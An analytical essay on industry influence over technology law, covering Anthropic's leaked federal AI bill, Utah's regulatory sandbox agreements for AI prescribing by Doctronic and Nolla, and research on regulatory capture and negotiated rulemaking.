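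Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, replied that the workplace comparison counted against the draft, because workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thought ordinary workplace dangers were a poor guide, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down and argue about it later. He wrote that it could already do so in practice, citing Anthropic's Fable 5, but only in an improvised way that had damaged relations with American allies.

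Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. The company's dispute with the Pentagon gave it grounds for that fear. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against officials who want to punish a company for its politics, but the draft could have offered that protection after an emergency order as well as before one.

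Cimino defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by saying it came from California law. The Great American AI Act used the same numbers. But California uses them to help determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft also used them to determine when the government could act, and a threshold suitable for planning can be too high for emergency intervention. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

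### After the leak

About a week after the leak, disagreements with Anthropic stalled a separate Senate bill on the risks of advanced AI, according to unnamed sources cited by the news outlet Punchbowl and relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had been close to proposing the bill. If the report is true, it suggests that one company's objections could delay a bill whose sponsors included the Senate majority leader. It is unclear from the report whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker.

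On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a different law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

- risk assessments for models;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement;
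- measures to control the pace of frontier development.

The last three would bind companies more tightly than the leaked draft's twice-yearly evaluations. An evaluator working inside a company, for instance, might notice a danger months before a scheduled test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily begun to work with such evaluators. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted without argument that careful companies could keep the risks small.

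Amodei called his list an early outline, and it contains no bill text. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company did not yet know whether it could turn them into law. Until it does so, the leaked draft remains the best evidence of what Anthropic asked legislators to enact.

Amodei distanced himself from that draft on December 7. He said that congressional offices had requested the text, that he had not read it himself, and that his team had gone beyond the intended scope, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. Cimino had described the same document as a translation of the company's published ideas. Both said that Congress had asked for the draft, but they differed on whether the team did what the company wanted. A congressional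 office that received the finished draft would still have had every reason to treat it as Anthropic's position.

Anthropic had planned to show its draft bill to only a few offices, but someone gave it to Politico, so outsiders could read and criticize it before any member of Congress introduced it. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes. Google's part in the Nevada bill had drawn much less scrutiny.

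### The companies' election spending

AI companies and their investors also spent money on who would write the laws. Three of the early commitments show how they divided:

| Fund | Main source of money | Early commitment | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | More than $100 million (August 2025) | One light national standard instead of many state laws |
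| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million (February 2026) | Candidates who favor AI safeguards |
| Meta's California fund | Meta | $20 million (2025) | State candidates who favor light regulation |

These are initial sums, not totals for the election. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not prove OpenAI's position. By September, OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules. Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who criticized the Great American AI Act, was one of Public First's leaders, which is a reason to check his arguments against the bill's text.

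Bores was among those who criticized the leaked draft of Anthropic's bill, even though he supports AI safeguards and Anthropic had donated to that side.

Unlike a draft bill, a $100 million campaign fund can change who the legislators are. It can also influence state legislators it never spends money on, because any of them thinking of sponsoring a bill like RAISE could see what happened to the last sponsor who ran for higher office.

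## Utah's permits for AI that prescribes medicine

AI companies could release general-purpose models without permission, but they need it for an AI that prescribes medicine. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Legislators assumed those professionals would be human, just as they had assumed drivers would be. Google faced a weaker legal obstacle in Nevada in 2011, because driverless cars were probably already legal there, whereas Utah prohibits practicing a licensed profession without a license.

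Two companies obtained Utah's permission for AI that prescribes medicine without a statute of their own. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, and Nolla Health's began issuing new prescriptions for acne on October 5, 2026. Both companies take part in Utah's regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state temporarily suspends some rules for a company under agreed conditions and supervision.

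### How a company gets an agreement

Utah's legislature created the sandbox in 2024 through Senate Bill 149, which also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the procedure. A company tells the office what its product does, who would use it and which Utah rule blocks it. If the product is medical, outside clinicians examine the evidence and the risks, and most applicants revise their proposals several times. The office then negotiates an agreement with the company and the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which must also sign it.

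The resulting "regulatory mitigation agreement" names the rules the state will set aside. By law it must also specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the disclosures to consumers and the reports the company must submit. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of the same length. The office must audit participants and can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that its cars were unsafe, but Utah's office could end an agreement without such a finding.

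Each agreement covers one company, so a rival has to negotiate its own. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, reported that about 40 proposals were waiting for review.

### Doctronic's agreement

Doctronic brought its proposal to Utah, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic cofounder Adam Oskowitz said the company chose the state partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox." Utah and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

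A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, and the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title, gives the company several kinds of relief:

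- The division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice.
- The AI counts as meeting certain duties in the telehealth law if it follows the procedure in Doctronic's own proposal.
- The AI does not have to create medical records and make them available to patients, as telehealth providers must.
- The division will not discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, as long as the physician did not deal directly with the patient or another provider.

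Michigan's 2016 law similarly treated a driving system as meeting the legal requirements for a driver. Utah's version is narrower because Doctronic has to follow a state-approved written procedure.

In return, Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. Anyone the AI harms can still sue.

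### Who wrote the terms

Doctronic supplied the safety protocol, and its ten-page proposal became part of the contract, including its claim to have built "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant." The proposal sets out when physicians must review the AI's work and what the company will measure. Doctronic also offered to recommend the list of drugs. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also incorporates that company's "final proposal and safety protocol." The main clauses of the two contracts are so similar that the office probably started from its own template.

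State officials say they changed Doctronic's plan substantially. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), medical professionals suggested many adjustments before the launch, many of which were included in the final version. But the contract requires the office to keep the company's application as a protected record. Outsiders can therefore read the final terms but cannot compare them with the application, whereas in California they could compare Anthropic's 2024 letter with the bill.

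The original contract required a physician to approve renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients, an average of little more than one patient for each of the nearly 200 drugs. The office now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a painkiller ingredient, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

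The state has less freedom to add safeguards under the newer contract, with Nolla. Doctronic must follow any other safeguards the office prescribes, while Nolla must follow only those in its agreement, and all parties must sign any change to Nolla's protocol. The office can still threaten to end the agreement if Nolla refuses a change.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the Doctronic pilot only after the launch, more than ten weeks after the contract was signed. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share results with the board. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter on April 20, 2026, asking the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started taking a drug that interacts with the one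 being refilled. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which were on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. It said physicians were still approving every renewal and noted that the board's role was advisory. It also criticized the members for acting outside a public meeting, but invited them to review the pilot's data and future proposals. A working group of board members now discusses new proposals with the office before an agreement is signed, but the physicians still cannot veto them.

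Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk," according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They said 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, which would be about 37,500 deaths. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these, because the 30 percent includes patients who cannot afford their medicine.

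Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Physicians have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but their warnings about particular drugs can be checked against clinical evidence. Utah shortened Doctronic's drug list after safety concerns.

### The first results

Before the launch, the main evidence was a study by Doctronic's own staff, including both founders. It found that the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care consultations. Utah officials said the analysis helped them decide to proceed, according to Medical Economics (2026). But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, and relying on the company's evidence left the state open to information capture. Eric Bressman,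 a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state should have demanded data on refills first and was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith."

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved in 97 percent of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned.

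The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those. Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might help patients, but the earlier agreement rates would then apply to an older version of the system.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, although the state has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the results are also little evidence of how the service would work without them.

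The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits in a status report at about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### Nolla's three stages

Nolla's AI diagnoses mild acne and chooses a treatment, which is a harder task than renewing a prescription that a physician has already written. The state offset this by limiting it to low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. The AI must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service costs from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician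 review:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves in advance | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

The office's own account of Nolla's stages describes some stricter rules. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a "hard stop," a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment. In the last stage, physicians must check at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month.

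These passing scores improve on Doctronic's original contract, which listed what to measure but set no minimum. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes higher passing scores for another company, Legion Health, which must exceed 98 percent agreement over 250 cases and then 99 percent over the next 1,000. A lower passing score for acne creams is reasonable if the disagreements are about which cream would work better, but less reasonable if they are about whether a treatment is safe.

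Nolla's contract also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Doctronic's terms had included such a disclaimer, which a JAMA Health Forum commentary criticized, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

### What 500 cases without a serious error can show

Even if physicians review Nolla's first 500 patients and find no serious errors, the true error rate could be above zero, because a rare error may not have happened yet.

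Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of none in 500 is (1 − *p*)^500. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

If the true error rate were above about 0.6 percent, a run of 500 cases without an error would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

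| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 2,950 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 1,190 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 240 |

Reviewing 500 cases could rule out a common danger but not one that affects one patient in 1,000. That may be good enough for an acne cream, whose worst effects are usually mild, but not for a blood thinner. The calculation holds only if the reviewers catch every error and later patients resemble the first 500. If the company updates its AI, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the new version.

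Sampling in the last stage can miss errors too. If a company issues 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten contain a serious error, a random 10 percent sample has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.9^10), and a 5 percent sample has about a 40 percent chance. On average, the larger sample would include only one of the ten. Pharmacists and patients would have to notice the others, so complaints and reports of harm are as important as the sample.

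### The federal law question

Utah can waive only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, while states license the people who practice medicine. An AI prescriber falls under both federal and state authority, as does driving software, because the federal government regulates vehicles and states license drivers.

A New England Journal of Medicine article by Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen raises two problems under federal law, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Doctronic's system may need FDA review as a medical device before use, and it may conflict with misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar*, a commentary, argues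 that the system meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance.

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot and has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. A later administration could change that approach, and a Utah agreement would not protect the company from federal enforcement.

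On licensing, Utah says that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who remains responsible for it. The office says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched." This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract, in which the division agrees not to discipline physicians whose only role in a renewal is having their name on it. If the AI eventually works without advance approval, a court might ask whether such a physician prescribed anything.

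### Sandboxes and licenses elsewhere

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. Utah's agreements can last three years at most, including extensions. A federal sandbox could in principle remove obstacles that Utah cannot, but a ten-year waiver would allow an experiment to run much longer before a decision on a permanent rule.

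Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have gone further and introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir. Utah's office is also considering permanent licenses, among other options. One of its ideas is a "digital residency," in which the state would monitor an AI system after the FDA had evaluated its training, much as a new doctor works under supervision after medical school.

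## Capture or co-design: what the evidence shows

Utah relied on Doctronic for most of its early evidence about the company's product, much as Nevada had relied on Google. Individual cases cannot show how often such reliance leads to capture, so researchers have studied AI policy more widely by interviewing insiders, reading hearing transcripts and counting the sources that companies cite. They have learned a good deal about how companies try to influence policy, but much less about how often those attempts succeed.

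### What policy experts report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

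| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding, computing power and jobs for researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
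| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and favors | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Only one expert mentioned the flood of paper that Wagner described at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nine worried that companies withhold information. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can always produce more.

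Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The former staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays little to comply while its rivals have to catch up. SB 53 could have had that effect.

The numbers reflect which channels the experts noticed, which may differ from the ones that work best. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any state had enacted a frontier AI law. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation, and people who favor different goals will disagree about which laws count as captured.

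Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They searched news coverage of major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies used a method of influence, but they rarely show conclusively whether it changed a law.

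### Hearings and safety claims

Agenda-setting is easier to observe in public hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead so that American values prevail. Industry supplied many of the witnesses, but its exact share is unclear because Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place and describes industry as ten of sixteen participants in another.

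Senators dropped some of the companies' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators that he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." He also said that the pause in AI development some experts had called for was not going to happen.

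This is suggestive, but the senators may have held these views before any witness spoke. Academics also promoted AI's benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a letter calling for a pause, estimated that AI with general human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach assumes the technology will never live up to such promises, an assumption that has become harder to defend as models have improved.

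*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety work to influence officials. It builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that software can help a company avoid an existing law. For example, if encryption prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, the company cannot give their contents to investigators. Yew and Judge add that companies can use technology to shape future law, and their main example is the testing of AI models.

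Leading developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies say the science of testing is too young. Anthropic told California in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Governments and companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promises look like an adequate substitute for law.

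The companies' two claims are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to justify caution and still too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge do not say that the safety measures fail, and they do not quantify the measures' effect on any law. SB 53 is mixed evidence for their argument, because it made the voluntary frameworks enforceable but let the companies decide most of what the frameworks contain.

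### What companies put in public comments

If companies overwhelm officials with information, the comments they send to federal agencies should show it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 40 AI proceedings at ten agencies, some of them proposed rules and others requests for information. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text.

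They used a language model to find every source that each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against about 100 comments they had labeled by hand. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same, typical length:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
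| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Business | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

The top four groups all cited significantly more than businesses did, but did not differ significantly from one another. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor, in which firms rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal arguments.

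About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55 percent of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

These results count against the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone. They are weaker evidence against information capture in general, for three reasons.

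Wagner's theory is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes part of the difference in volume. In the researchers' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, assuming they used natural logarithms. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore cite about as many sources as the university's.

A count of citations can also miss the information that gives companies their advantage. If a developer describes an unpublished safety test, the agency learns something it could not learn elsewhere, but the comment may cite nothing. The researchers also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions.

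The study does not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Why private drafting escapes the data

An agency usually asks for comments after it has chosen a question or written a proposal. Wei and colleagues interviewed an executive at a European think tank who thought the period before a draft exists was potentially the most important, because the first framing largely determines what the law looks like. The executive said that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry.

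A register of meetings does not record what a company asked for. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A researcher relying only on public statements would misjudge those companies' positions.

Almost none of the drafting in the cases covered so far would appear in a database of federal comments. Outsiders know about Google's part in Nevada's drafting sessions partly because Bryant Walker Smith attended one, and about Anthropic's draft because someone leaked it. Researchers who rely on the documents that are easiest to collect may therefore underestimate company influence.

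### Why officials need company knowledge

Private access can also have a legitimate purpose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only a frontier model's developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws, watching for illicit use and giving the government a model to test before release. Officials who write rules on these subjects without consulting developers may demand something impossible or miss a cheaper precaution.

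Company experts can be both helpful and self-interested. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They offered "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited their employer. A legislator without independent advice would struggle to tell the two apart.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) concludes from this dependence that legislatures should rarely write laws for a particular technology. Officials lack the knowledge to do it well, so they turn to the industry, which then shapes the rules to protect established companies. Dickinson would rather let courts apply the general law of fraud, negligence and contract. This approach would have avoided Michigan's dispute over who counted as a manufacturer. But courts applying general law act mostly after someone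 has been harmed, and they could not have let Doctronic do what Utah's licensing law forbade.

### What happened when agencies negotiated rules

The best evidence on joint drafting comes from older federal rules, many of them environmental. In negotiated rulemaking, officials and representatives of the affected groups form a committee and try to agree on a text the agency can propose as a rule. Advocates expected this to save time, reduce lawsuits and produce better rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006).

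*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that negotiating rules neither saved time nor reduced lawsuits. Opponents challenged 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Across all federal agencies, negotiated rules took just under two and a half years on average, ranging from about six months to nearly seven years.

Twelve rules is a small sample, and agencies may have chosen to negotiate rules that were already contentious. Philip Harter, a longtime advocate of negotiation, also disputed how Coglianese had measured time and lawsuits. Coglianese defended the results in a later article.

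*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarizes a study in which Langbein and Neil Kerwin compared participants in negotiated EPA rulemakings with participants in ordinary ones. Businesses, environmental groups and officials all rated negotiation more favorably on almost every measure, including how much they had learned and how good they thought the rules were.

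The groups had about the same influence on the agency under negotiated rulemaking as under ordinary rulemaking. Participants in both thought that the EPA itself and big business had the most influence. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation might allow partial capture, but no more than ordinary rulemaking does. Smaller groups bore disproportionate costs, but this did not seem to give their richer partners undue influence over the results.

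Participants' satisfaction with a rule does not show that it is good for everyone else. The study did not independently measure the quality of the rules, and the EPA helped fund it. People who spend months negotiating may also persuade themselves that the effort was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein answer that 95 percent of the participants named something they disliked.

The findings support joint drafting under particular conditions. Federal law required the agency to announce the negotiation, form an official committee and let anyone the rule might significantly affect apply to join. The agency then had to publish the result for the usual public comment. Accounts of Nevada's drafting sessions mention officials, Google and carmakers, but no safety groups. The drafting of the European code of practice came closer to the federal conditions, although AI developers also had separate workshops.

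### Five cases compared

| Case | Who supplied the text? | Who else had a say? | Does it shut out rivals? | What can the state learn? | Can the state stop the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2011 | Google asked for it; author unknown | Motor vehicle department; carmakers | No, but Google already met the mileage rule | Little; draft rules let testers keep crash data | Yes, by suspending a license |
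| Michigan, 2016 | GM and other carmakers | Rival companies; a cities' group | Partly, through a million-mile test for some newcomers | Incident summaries, at no set interval | Only under general registration law |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Wiener's office; companies' share unknown | Governor's experts; safety groups; trade groups | No; large developers have the most duties | Frameworks and incident reports, but no audits | No power to block a release |
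| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown before the leak | No; large developers have the most duties | Incident reports and regular outside evaluations | Only after winning in court |
| Utah's pilots, 2025–2026 | Companies wrote the protocols; full extent of state changes unknown | Outside clinicians; medical board after Doctronic's launch | Each rival needs its own agreement | Regular reports and audits | Yes, at any time |

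Who wrote a law is a poor guide to how much control the state keeps. Google helped shape Nevada's rules, yet they allowed the state to suspend a license. SB 53 gives California no power to block a model, although it came from a senator whose previous bill most of the large AI companies had fought. Knowing who wrote a bill mainly helps legislators decide which clauses to check.

Michigan comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the record shows both what GM wanted and what carmakers supplied. But legislators widened the definition of a manufacturer, and nobody appears to have measured whether the remaining conditions kept any company out. There is therefore strong evidence that GM tried to shape the market through law, but weaker evidence that the enacted law left the public worse off.

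Utah's pilots resemble co-design more than capture, because officials changed the companies' plans and kept the final say. The main failure was involving the medical board only after Doctronic launched, when the drug list had become harder to change.

### How cars differ from AI models

A robotaxi's mistakes usually happen in front of other people. A fire crew can see a robotaxi blocking the street, and researchers can compare robotaxis' crash rates with human drivers'. Companies can still hide important facts, as the Cruise case showed, but someone outside the company usually knows that something happened.

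An AI model may cause harm inside a private conversation or on the developer's own computers, where outsiders have no reason to look. Frontier AI laws also cover catastrophes that have not happened, so there is no accident rate to compare. As with Utah's first few hundred prescriptions, a clean record cannot rule out a rare but serious failure. States that oversee AI models therefore depend more on outside testers and on employees who report problems.

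Each side's bargaining power also depends on whether existing law already allows the product. Doctronic could not open its service until Utah agreed, so the state could demand reports in return. AI companies could already release their models, so those that wanted no regulation benefited from every delay, and legislators had to make concessions to pass a frontier AI law. Self-driving cars fell in between, because they were probably legal but companies wanted certainty.

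In both industries, rivalry helps legislators because one company's engineers and lawyers will explain what is wrong with another's proposal. Google did this in Michigan, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done it over liability. But rivals tend to keep quiet about things they all want, such as light crash-reporting requirements for robotaxis or national AI rules that replace some state rules.

The largest difference is in what a government can stop. California can take a company's cars off its roads, and it barred Waymo from freeways within days. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and Ball notes that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. Suspending these models after release would be too late, so the government would need to check them beforehand.

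### Which safeguards would help

Wei and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary. The case for most safeguards rests on what went wrong without them, since few researchers have tested them directly.

A legislature could require a bill's sponsors to name anyone who supplied text and to publish the original draft. This would take little effort. It would have shown who wrote Nevada's bill, and it would help the many sponsors who do not know where their own bills came from. Anthropic promised to revise its draft within days of outsiders reading it. But a company could avoid such a rule by giving its advice orally, and most experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence.

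**In-house technical staff.** Wei and colleagues consider expertise in government an urgent need. Wen found that lobbying was less closely tied to copying in well-staffed legislatures, which supports their view. Governments must also pay these employees themselves. Companies have helped fund technical positions in Congress, and the former staffer thought that extra expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the strictest rules. That could reflect better understanding or the industry's outlook.

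Good staff may also leave for the industry. One expert recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Limits on such moves would reduce the conflict of interest but might make it harder to recruit people who know the technology.

Wen found that public hearings were associated with less copying, which is encouraging, though the hearings may not be the cause. A hearing does little good if nobody comes prepared to argue against the bill, as happened in Nevada in 2011. The Senate hearings that Leach studied had plenty of witnesses, but many came from the industry. Legislatures could pay the costs of smaller groups or appoint a public advocate to question the company's evidence. Either would take time, which is a drawback when a dangerous product is already in use.

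**Rights to data** would probably help most, because public comment cannot replace facts that only the company has. For example, California had to wait for the full Cruise video, and mileage figures for Waymo's competitors are missing. Officials also need staff who can interpret the data, and some of it should be public so that others can check the officials' work. Yew and Judge note that the United Kingdom's AI safety institute often withholds its test results, citing security and intellectual property.

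Putting an expiry date on a permission makes the company return with evidence, as Utah's agreements do after 12 months or less. Expiry dates also suit laws that stop states or cities from making their own rules, because legislators can check whether the promised benefits arrived. But by the time they expire, a popular service may have become too big to ban. Expiry dates are a poor choice for crash reporting, audits and whistleblower protections, because a company could end those duties just by blocking their renewal.
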